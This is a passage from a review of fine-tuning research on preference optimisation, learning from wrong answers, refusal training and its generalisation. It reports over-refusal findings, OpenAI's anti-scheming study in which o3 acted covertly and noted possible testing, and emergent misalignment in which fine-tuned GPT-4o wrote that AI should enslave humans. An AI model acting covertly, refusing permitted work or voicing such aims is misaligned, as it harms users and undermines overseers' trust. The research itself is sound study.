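DPO improved on SFT despite DPO's flaw, and the fixes for that flaw added less than two points. Cho and colleagues ran each setting once on a benchmark of 541 instructions, so differences this small could be due to chance.

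Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, address another side effect. A rejected answer usually contains good grammar and often some sound reasoning, which heavy penalties can damage. SLIME includes a light SFT term for the preferred answer. It also pushes the two answers apart, but only until the preferred one is about 4.5 times as likely. Finally, it discourages the model from making any token of the rejected answer too rare. For a token with probability p, this last term is

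0.1 × [log(1 + e^(−log p − 1.25))]^2.5

which is about 0.01 when p is 0.5, 0.2 when p is 0.1, and 2.1 when p is 0.01.

Afanasyev and Iov report that SLIME beat DPO on two tests of general assistance, with three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, but they used only one random seed. The design also assumes that rejected answers are worth partly preserving, while a developer might want weapon-making instructions to become much rarer than SLIME would allow.

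### Only rewards or only penalties

DPO and ORPO make one answer more likely and another less likely at the same time, so their results don't show how much making the second answer less likely contributes. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two effects in RL on 7,500 mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote eight answers per problem. They trained one copy only on its right answers, making them more likely, and another only on its wrong answers, making them less likely.

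One study measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only with penalties for wrong answers worked about as well as standard RL on the first attempt, and better when the model had 256 attempts. Training only with rewards for right answers also improved the first attempt, but with more than eight attempts the model solved fewer problems than it had before training, because it had learned to repeat a narrow set of successful answers.

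The difference was larger with Qwen3-4B, which Zhu, Xia and colleagues trained and tested with its "thinking" mode for long reasoning turned off. It scored 94.0% on the first attempt after training with penalties alone and 93.9% after GRPO, while rewards alone brought no improvement. The untrained model already scored 94.5% in thinking mode, so the penalties probably brought out an existing ability rather than teaching a new one.

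The effect on individual tokens helps to explain this. When the request was to name a prime number below ten, one step of SFT on "Seven" lowered the probability of "Five", which is also right. A penalty on "Nine" of the same step size does this instead:

| Token | Before | After a penalty on "Nine" |
|---|---|---|
| Seven (right) | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Five (right) | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Nine (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.13 |

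The penalty frees some probability, which goes mostly to the answers that were already most likely. That works well when most of those answers are right. If the other likely answers were "One" and "Four", the penalty would make those wrong answers more likely.

The results in *Mirage or Method?* (2025) fit this account. Rewards alone and penalties alone both worked when models were already good at a task, but rewards alone consistently did better on logic problems where the models were weak. A base model that rarely refuses could have the same trouble with harmful requests, since penalising one set of dangerous instructions might mostly make another set more likely. Developers would first have to teach it to refuse, which SFT can do.

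*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) concludes that RL needs both right and wrong answers, because the right ones sharpen good reasoning and the wrong ones encourage exploration. Shenfeld and colleagues had found that rewards alone were enough to limit forgetting. These findings are compatible, because a model can keep its older skills while its answers to each new problem become more alike.

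Learning from wrong answers doesn't strictly require RL. *NFT* (2025) introduces negative-aware fine-tuning, a supervised method that trains on a model's own right and wrong answers. A supervised loss can do this because the model's answers are a mixture. If a share a of them are right,

π_old(y | x) = a · π_right(y | x) + (1 − a) · π_wrong(y | x)

where π_right describes the right answers and π_wrong the wrong ones. With the mixture fixed, raising an answer's probability under π_wrong must lower it under π_right. Training can therefore fit the wrong answers in the usual supervised way and still produce a model that avoids them. In mathematics, NFT did much better than supervised methods without negative feedback and about as well as GRPO. The two are mathematically equivalent when every answer comes from the current version of the model.

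### Turning bad answers into examples

Developers can also keep the ordinary SFT loss and change how they present the bad answers. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions two methods from 2024 that label bad answers as bad. For example, a training prompt could ask for a wrong solution when the answer that follows is flawed, and for a right solution when it is sound. After training, the prompt would always ask for a right solution. No training step directly penalises the flawed answer, so the method works only if the model learns to rely on the label.

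In *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned the mistakes of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, into training questions that correct them. When the model mistook a travel book for a recipe book, they added "Is this a travel book?", with the answer yes, and "Is this a recipe book?", with the answer no. For longer descriptions, GPT-4 compared the model's answer with a reference, looked for errors from a prepared list and wrote the new questions.

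They compared this with more SFT on the reference answers and with several versions of DPO. The table shows the total change in points over three benchmarks of each kind, after training on 10,000 examples from one dataset:

| Training | Standard image questions | Broader comprehension | Avoiding made-up details |
|---|---|---|---|
| More SFT | −1.8 | +0.4 | +5.1 |
| SIMA, the best version of DPO overall | +1.5 | +2.2 | +9.6 |
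| SFT with corrections | +2.3 | +4.6 | +11.8 |

Leaving the reference answers out of the training data made almost no difference, so most of the gain came from the corrections. But the corrections gave the model no negative feedback in the strict sense, because c was 1 throughout. The model's mistakes only determined which good examples it needed. Some of the gain may also have come from practice with short questions about details, which appear in several of the benchmarks.

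Zhu, Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary SFT falls behind DPO because it doesn't use rejected answers. One of their tests suggests that this is at most part of the reason. On three benchmarks, more SFT averaged 62.5 and DPO 63.7. Adding a KL penalty to SFT raised its average to 63.2, closing more than half of the gap without any rejected answers.

DPO did do better on the worst answers. On one dataset, GPT-4 graded accuracy from 0 to 10, and the ten worst answers averaged 0.40 before training, 0.70 after SFT with corrections and 1.72 after one version of DPO. Ten answers is a very small sample, and another dataset showed little difference. If the pattern is real, penalising bad answers may matter more for safety than average scores suggest, since one very harmful answer can outweigh small improvements in many others. Zhu, Wang and colleagues say it is unclear whether their method would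 reduce offensive or toxic text.

### Copying wrong reasoning

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, did something that should have been harmful. They ran ordinary SFT on wrong solutions, with no label and no correction. Qwen3-8B wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and they trained copies of five models on either right or wrong ones. These are the average scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

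| Training solutions | Mathematics | General reasoning | Planning and medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.95 | 44.49 | 43.03 |
| Right | 53.51 | 51.44 | 50.99 |
| Wrong | 53.48 | 66.19 | 55.40 |
| Both | 52.66 | 65.60 | 55.17 |

Across the five models, training on wrong solutions led to general reasoning scores 12 points higher than training on right ones. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the useful steps in the wrong solutions and to their reasoning, which is more varied than in the right ones. The models also learned the wrong solutions more gradually, which may have limited overfitting, and the models' answers on other subjects became more varied. Hou and colleagues likewise found that wrong answers with mostly sound steps were useful to copy.

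The size of the effect is open to doubt. Tian and colleagues had another model sort the mathematics solutions marked wrong by type of error, and it put 2,599 of 3,660 under "Evaluation System" and only 27 under calculation. If "Evaluation System" refers to problems with the marking, as the name suggests, many of those solutions may have been correct.

The benchmarks may also have measured answer format, as they seem to have in Hou and colleagues' work. The largest gain, 17 points, was on MMLU-Pro, where the untrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.5, far below chance, despite scoring 66.5 on MMLU. Models trained on wrong solutions may have ended their answers in more varied ways, which would have let the scoring program read more of them. When Tian and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions instead, training on wrong solutions beat training on right ones by only one to two points on average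 in other subjects.

### Penalties or variety

Models have improved both when training penalised wrong answers (c = −1) and when it had them copy wrong answers (c = +1), so the penalty can't be the only cause of the improvement. Both treatments kept the models' answers more varied than training on right answers alone did, and this variety probably accounts for some of the benefit.

Results from Tian and colleagues' training method support this. The method gives more weight to examples whose loss is falling slowly, whether or not their answers are correct. On unfamiliar subjects, Qwen2.5-7B scored 5.5 points higher with this method than with SFT on correct solutions. Developers could get some of the same variety without bad answers by training on several different good answers to each request.

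But penalising wrong answers does seem to help models that are already good at a task. Di and colleagues started with three models that had been trained with RL and compared several ways to use wrong answers, including SFT on them, as Tian and colleagues had done, and DPO with them as the rejected answers. To get convincing mistakes for DPO, they used RL to train a separate model, rewarding it for reasoning that looked sound but led to a wrong result. In one example, their reward model scored such a mistake at 3.34 and the correct solution at 3.21. DPO against these near misses was the only method that improved on RL for all three models, with an average gain of about two points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This agrees with Hamdan and Yuret's finding that near misses are the most useful wrong answers.

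A cleaner test would train copies of one model on the same answers, changing only the value of c for the wrong ones: −1, 0 or +1. Another copy would replace the wrong answers with an equal number of varied right ones. If it did as well as the copy penalised for wrong answers (c = −1), varied right answers would be enough. The result could differ between ordinary and harmful requests, so developers would need to test both.

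## Does training on refusals carry over to harmful requests unlike the examples?

A model trained to refuse one kind of harmful request usually refuses other kinds too, but it often also starts refusing harmless requests that resemble them. Some of the apparent generalisation is therefore just a greater readiness to refuse. The refusals can fade when developers later fine-tune the model on harmless data. SFT on a narrow set of bad answers can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

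### A few hundred safety pairs

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found that several popular instruction-tuned models were highly unsafe because they had been trained only to be helpful. The researchers then fine-tuned models such as LLaMA on instruction data that included a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the total. The models became much safer and did about as well as before on standard benchmarks. Models trained on too many safety examples, however, refused safe requests that looked unsafe.

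In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the recipe with newer base models. They mixed 20,000 examples from Alpaca with 1,000 safety pairs, just under 5% of the total. Each pair consisted of a harmful request from HH-RLHF and a safe reply written by GPT-4o. They tested the models on 938 harmful requests from five other collections, and a classifier judged whether each answer was safe.

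They measured over-refusal on several sets of harmless requests. XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 handwritten requests that share words or topics with harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process. OR-Bench has 1,319 that a language model generated from alarming words. The results were, in per cent:

| Base model | Harmful requests answered safely | XSTest requests refused | OR-Bench requests refused |
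|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72 | 27 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95 | 34 | 66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 93 | 21 | 41 |

After training on 1,000 examples from one collection, the two larger models gave safe answers to more than nine in ten harmful requests from other collections. But the larger Qwen model also refused two-thirds of the harmless requests in OR-Bench.

Since a model could avoid every harmful answer by refusing everything, researchers have to report both harmful answers and false refusals. How often each error occurs in practice depends on how common each kind of request is. Suppose 10,000 requests include 100 harmful ones and 500 harmless ones that look alarming. A model that refuses 95% of the first group and 34% of the second correctly refuses 95 requests and wrongly refuses 170. Both test sets consist entirely of difficult cases, so they greatly overstate how often an ordinary user's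 harmless requests would be refused.

### Why refusals spread

Lu and colleagues trace the good and the bad generalisation to the same cause. When SFT makes an answer y more likely for a request x, it also changes the probability of y for other requests. For the answer's first token, which largely determines whether the model refuses, the change for another request x′ is roughly

Δ log π(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

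K measures how strongly a parameter change that affects the output for x also affects the output for x′. For example, if the model learns to refuse "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?", it also becomes more likely to refuse "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?" when K is large for that pair of questions.

They estimated K for 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary requests. K between the harmful requests and the look-alikes was high throughout SFT, so training made the model more likely to refuse both without teaching it to tell them apart. Even for ordinary requests, such as a description of how a hurricane forms, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training. The sample is small and the formula covers only one token and one small training step, but the result explains why developers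 find it hard to make a model refuse new harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

Their remedy, contrastive refinement, comes before the safety training. They used the 250 XSTest requests and 500 harmful ones to train the model's lower layers to represent requests from the same group similarly and requests from different groups differently. Then they ran the same SFT as before. For comparison, they also tried adding the XSTest requests, with helpful answers, to the SFT data.

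Each cell gives the share of OR-Bench requests refused, followed by the share of harmful requests answered safely:

| Base model | Ordinary safety SFT | XSTest requests added to the SFT data | Contrastive refinement first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 / 72 | 31 / 77 | 17 / 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66 / 95 | 47 / 95 | 29 / 94 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41 / 93 | 41 / 91 | 15 / 91 |

Contrastive refinement reduced false refusals in all three models and lowered safety scores by at most two points. Adding the same requests to the SFT data helped only one model on OR-Bench. The contrastive stage directly trains the model on how a harmless question about Python processes differs from a harmful one, whereas an SFT example only pairs the question with a helpful answer.

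GPT-4o mini rated the method's answers above those from ordinary safety SFT only about 46% of the time for the two larger models. Llama's score on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 45% to 39%. The over-refusal figures come from a search for stock refusal phrases, which would miss refusals worded differently.

### From political manipulation to other harms

A harder test of generalisation is to train on one kind of harm and test on others. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) did this with political manipulation. They had in mind a product such as a civics tutor, which should refuse to write propaganda about an election but still answer factual questions about it.

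Qwen3-8B wrote its own refusals to about 40,000 generated requests for political manipulation, with an instruction to refuse added to each prompt. On the first attempt, it gave no usable refusal to 8,009 requests, or 19.9%. Developers often drop such requests, although the model may need training on them most. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions left only 79 without a usable refusal.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the completed set, with no harmless examples. After four passes, the results were, in per cent:

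| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for political manipulation refused | 9.5 | 84.8 |
| Unsafe answers on three general tests of harm | 26.3 | 0.1 |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 2.0 | 74.0 |

Training on a single subject almost eliminated unsafe answers on the general tests, which cover many other harms. But the model also refused three-quarters of the harmless requests in XSTest, and López-Ávila and colleagues accept that they can't separate generalisation to other harms from a tendency to refuse everything. The training set contained nothing the model should answer, so refusing every request would have fitted it perfectly.

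Refusal training doesn't have to cause this much over-refusal. *ThinkSafe* (2026), whose recipe they adapted, trained the same model on refusals of many kinds of harm. It reports an average of 5.6% unsafe answers across the three general tests, and its model refused only 1.2% of XSTest requests. The two teams may have used different subsets of the tests, but the difference in over-refusal between 1.2% and 74% is too large for that to explain.

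### Adding the harmless side

López-Ávila and colleagues next added about 5,000 harmless requests with helpful answers. For these examples, they replaced the SFT loss with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. The model refused 15.2% of XSTest requests when the answers came from an outside dataset. It refused 5.2% when Qwen3-8B wrote the answers and a classifier checked them, although unsafe answers became slightly more common. This agrees with the evidence from Shenfeld and colleagues that training a model on its own answers changes it less, but the classifier's check may also have helped.

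Other harmless examples came from pairs of requests on the same topic with different aims. For instance, one request might ask for a message to frighten pensioners away from polling stations, and its partner might ask for a leaflet on how pensioners can vote by post. The researchers added only the harmless halves to a training set of refusals, then tested the model on 1,539 new pairs:

| | Without the harmless halves | With them |
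|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 32.9% | 4.2% |
| Harmful requests refused | 91.9% | 87.7% |

The model refused 443 fewer harmless requests, but also 64 fewer harmful ones. If both kinds of request are equally common, this is an improvement unless failing to refuse a harmful request is more than about seven times as bad as refusing a harmless one. A developer might accept that trade-off for requests about political leaflets but not for requests about weapons.

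The new pairs came from the same generator as the training pairs, but used an earlier batch of requests with different subtopics. They show that the boundary carries over to new subtopics, which is a smaller step than carrying over to a new kind of harm. Training on requests with a controlled mix of lengths also led models to refuse more requests for political manipulation at every length, with the greatest difference for requests of two to eight words.

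A third set contained 11,955 harmless requests on many subjects, with wording that looked dangerous. Training on it sharply reduced false refusals, but the paper is inconsistent about safety. Unsafe answers fell according to the text, but rose from near zero according to a chart caption. All these experiments used one random seed and mainly one model.

### Different wordings of one request

A model that refuses a harmful request may still answer a reworded version. Developers can add reworded harmful requests to the safety data, but if only harmful requests appear in unusual forms, the model may learn to refuse requests because of their form. It could then refuse harmless requests written in those forms and still answer harmful ones written in other ways.

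Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, built training data in which the form of a request does not indicate whether it is harmful. They put 250 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca into the same seven forms. In the training answers, the model first restates the underlying request in plain words, then gives the response it originally gave to the plain version. The method is ordinary SFT and needs no teacher model.

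A second version adds a penalty for treating different wordings of one request differently. After the model has restated the request, the training program computes

s(x) = highest logit of a refusal opening − highest logit of an answer opening

A positive score means the model leans towards refusing. For each request, the program samples three wordings and applies two penalties. The first is the variance of the three scores. The second applies when their average isn't positive enough for a harmful request or negative enough for a harmless one.

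Suppose three wordings of a harmful request score 5, 4 and −3, so the model would probably answer the third. The first penalty is the variance of the scores, 12.7. The second is the amount by which their average, 2, falls short of the required average. If the required average is 3, this penalty is 1. Raising the third score to 4 would cut the variance to 0.2 and bring the average to 4.3, which removes the second penalty. To raise that score, training lowers the logit of the most likely opening of an answer and raises the logit of a refusal's opening. This comes close to negative feedback because it directly penalises the start of an unwanted answer.

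The table compares both versions with ordinary SFT on refusals. "Reworded" is the share of altered harmful requests that the model refused, and "harmless" is the share of OR-Bench requests that it refused, both in per cent:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: reworded | Qwen2.5-7B: harmless | Llama 3.1 8B: reworded | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original assistant | 22.1 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 30.9 |
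| Ordinary refusal SFT | 36.0 | 78.9 | 53.5 | 75.4 |
| SFT on grouped wordings | 63.6 | 69.7 | 41.8 | 67.4 |
| Grouped wordings with penalties | 46.7 | 17.4 | 42.2 | 38.9 |

Grouping alone made Qwen much better at refusing reworded harmful requests but left over-refusal very high. The penalties reduced over-refusal while keeping more than half of the safety gain. On Llama, ordinary refusal SFT led to the most refusals of reworded harmful requests, but the model also refused three-quarters of the harmless ones.

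The penalties changed over-refusal in opposite directions on the two tests. Qwen's false refusals fell on OR-Bench but rose from 10.7% to 16.3% on XSTest, while Llama's rose on OR-Bench but fell from 14.4% to 12.9% on XSTest. A developer who used only one test could therefore misjudge the penalties' effect on either model.

The better evidence of generalisation comes from 15 types of attack absent from training. Averaged over three models, the attacks succeeded 47.2% of the time against the original assistants and 12.4% after training with the penalties. Wu and colleagues also tried SFT on the grouped wordings, followed by a second round on harmless requests in their plain form. The success rate was lower still, at 9.7%, but for every model this approach led to more false refusals on OR-Bench than the penalties did.

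### Reasoning about a written policy

A safety pair shows what to refuse but not why, so the model has to infer the rule. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI taught its o-series reasoning models the rules themselves. A model received a request and the relevant safety policy, reasoned about how the policy applied, and answered. A second model, which could also see the policy, selected the best examples. The researchers then removed the policy from the prompts and ran SFT on the reasoning and answers, so the model had to learn to recall the rules. Finally, they ran RL with a judge that could see the policy.

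Unlike SELF-ALIGN, deliberative alignment uses training examples that include the model's reasoning about the rules. Guan and colleagues reported that their models resisted attacks better, refused fewer harmless requests and generalised better to unfamiliar situations. Because the method combines SFT with RL, these results don't show how much SFT could achieve alone.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) applied deliberative alignment to covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. Across 26 tests unlike the training data, OpenAI's o3 acted covertly 13% of the time before this training and 0.4% afterwards. The trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, which could explain some of the improvement.

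SFT on safety reasoning does not reliably prevent over-refusal. Wu and colleagues reproduced RATIONAL, a 2025 method that trains a model to reason about safety before it replies. Their Qwen model refused 59.0% of reworded harmful requests, up from 22.1% for the original model, but it also refused 87.9% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench. Their Llama model refused 54.5% of the harmful requests and 52.7% of the harmless ones. RATIONAL uses different data and models from OpenAI's method and has no RL stage, and any of these differences could explain the weaker result.

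### Do refusals survive later fine-tuning?

Companies often fine-tune a finished assistant for their own purposes, which can weaken its refusals even when the new data are harmless. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, suggest that the form of the refusals is part of the reason. Half of Llama 3 8B Instruct's replies to 1,000 harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", whereas the most common opening for harmless requests accounted for only about 1% of replies.

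In one study, models learned a stock refusal much as they would any fixed sentence. In one test, a model learned to answer harmful requests with a stock refusal in about 100 training steps. It learned an unrelated sentence just as quickly, and both responses carried over to harmful requests it had not seen. The model could evidently recognise harmful requests, but it had connected them to a single string of words. Stock refusals were also unlikely under the original model, so training on them produced large updates. The gradient on the output layer was about eight times as large for a stock refusal as for a reply explaining what was wrong with the particular request.

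Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced stock refusals with explanations. They prompted instruction-tuned models to analyse why each request was harmful and respond accordingly. Two of the three models tended to give stock refusals, so the researchers first weakened that tendency. They then fine-tuned base models on 9,000 harmless examples and 1,000 safety pairs, followed by 10,000 harmless examples from Alpaca.

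The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, before and after the Alpaca stage:

| Base model | Stock refusals | An assistant's usual replies | Explanations of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 → 74.8 | 46.5 → 63.8 | 28.8 → 58.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9 → 86.5 | 18.3 → 73.2 | 10.5 → 70.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9 → 79.8 | 37.7 → 68.7 | 35.1 → 60.6 |

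Training on explanations gave the lowest rates of harmful answers at both stages, but the evidence that its effect lasts longer is mixed. Between the stages, Qwen's rate rose by 30 points with explanations, 26 with stock refusals and 17 with an assistant's usual replies. Llama was the only model whose rate rose least with explanations. Much of the advantage of explanations came from a lower rate at the first stage, and all the models ended up giving harmful answers to more than half the requests.

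Negative feedback didn't solve the problem either. Another Mistral model, trained with direct preference optimisation on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, gave harmful answers to 0.06% of requests before the Alpaca stage and 75.4% after it. A near-perfect score immediately after safety training is therefore weak evidence that the refusals will last.

Training on explanations barely changed over-refusal, with the Llama model refusing 9.6% of harmless XSTest requests, compared with 9.2% after training on stock refusals. The explanations may carry another risk, though. GPT-4o checked the AdvBench answers for usable harmful details. By a lenient standard, it found them in 20.8% of answers from the model trained on explanations, the lowest rate, and in 23.5% from the model trained on stock refusals. By a stricter standard, the rate was higher for explanations, at 5.2% compared with 4.0%. The details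 appeared in answers that complied with the request, and GPT-4o found none in those it classed as refusals.

### Fine-tuning on school mathematics

Zhang and colleagues found that training on school mathematics also reduced refusals, though it seems less likely than Alpaca's everyday requests to teach a model to answer whatever it is asked. They trained their Llama models for three passes over 7,473 problems from GSM8K. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 60.6% to 16.2% in the model trained on stock refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% in the one trained on explanations. Here the explanations lasted better, as the model trained on them kept about half of its refusals, compared with about a quarter for the other model.

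Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, measured both kinds of error after similar training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a finished assistant, on GSM8K. These are averages over five runs, in per cent:

| | Before | After ordinary SFT | After SFT with extra weight on the final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 95.5 | 81.0 | 85.7 |
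| Harmless requests refused | 19.8 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| Mathematics problems solved | 58.2 | 68.4 | 67.4 |

Refusals of harmful requests fell by 14.5 points, and refusals of harmless ones fell by 12.5. The difference between the two rates was 75.7 points before training and 73.7 afterwards, so the model told the two kinds of request apart almost as well as before. It had mainly become less likely to refuse any request, which a test with only harmful requests would not have shown. Training on political refusals had the opposite effect.

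The last column shows a partial remedy. The final answer makes up only about 5% of the tokens in a GSM8K solution, so ordinary SFT mostly trains the model on the working. Heimann and Jacob gave the final answer and the working equal total weight. This preserved about a third of the refusals that ordinary SFT lost, with little effect on mathematics. Giving the final answer even more weight raised refusals of harmful requests to 89.2%, but lowered the mathematics score to 64.8%. The method needs a short, clearly marked answer inside a longer text, so it wouldn't suit most instruction data.

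How much a model's refusals weaken also depends on the model and the training data. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct still refused 97.8% of harmful requests after training on GSM8K, but only 49.6% after training on Alpaca with the same settings. Lu and colleagues' account of how refusals spread suggests a reason: Alpaca's everyday requests probably have more in common with harmful requests than school mathematics does, so learning to answer them would make the model more likely to answer harmful requests too. Nobody has tested this by measuring K for the two datasets.

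### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Bad behaviour can generalise in the same way. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws, without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about politics, people or AI. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model a selection of open-ended questions and classed about 20% of its answers as misaligned. In some, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

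In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it to teach a computer security class. Models trained on this version showed no broad change, which suggests that the flaws in the code weren't the cause by themselves. The assistant's apparent purpose seems to have mattered, since it is malicious to give someone unsafe code secretly but not to give it to a teacher who asks for it. The affected model also differed from one that had simply lost its refusals, because it still refused many direct requests for harmful content.

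This result complicates the finding that models can benefit from copying wrong mathematics. Neither Hou and colleagues nor Tian and colleagues used benchmarks that would have revealed a change in how the models talked about people or power. Developers who train on flawed answers would need to test behaviour as well as accuracy.

Later work found the effect with other data and smaller models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports fine-tuning models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of these models' answers to general questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters.

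*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, identified patterns of activity inside the affected models that are associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening these patterns increased the misaligned behaviour, and weakening them reduced it. This supports the idea that narrow training can teach a model what sort of character to imitate, which then affects its answers on every subject. RL that rewarded bad answers had a similar effect, so the problem isn't specific to SFT. On the tests the researchers used, SFT on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the models' earlier behaviour.
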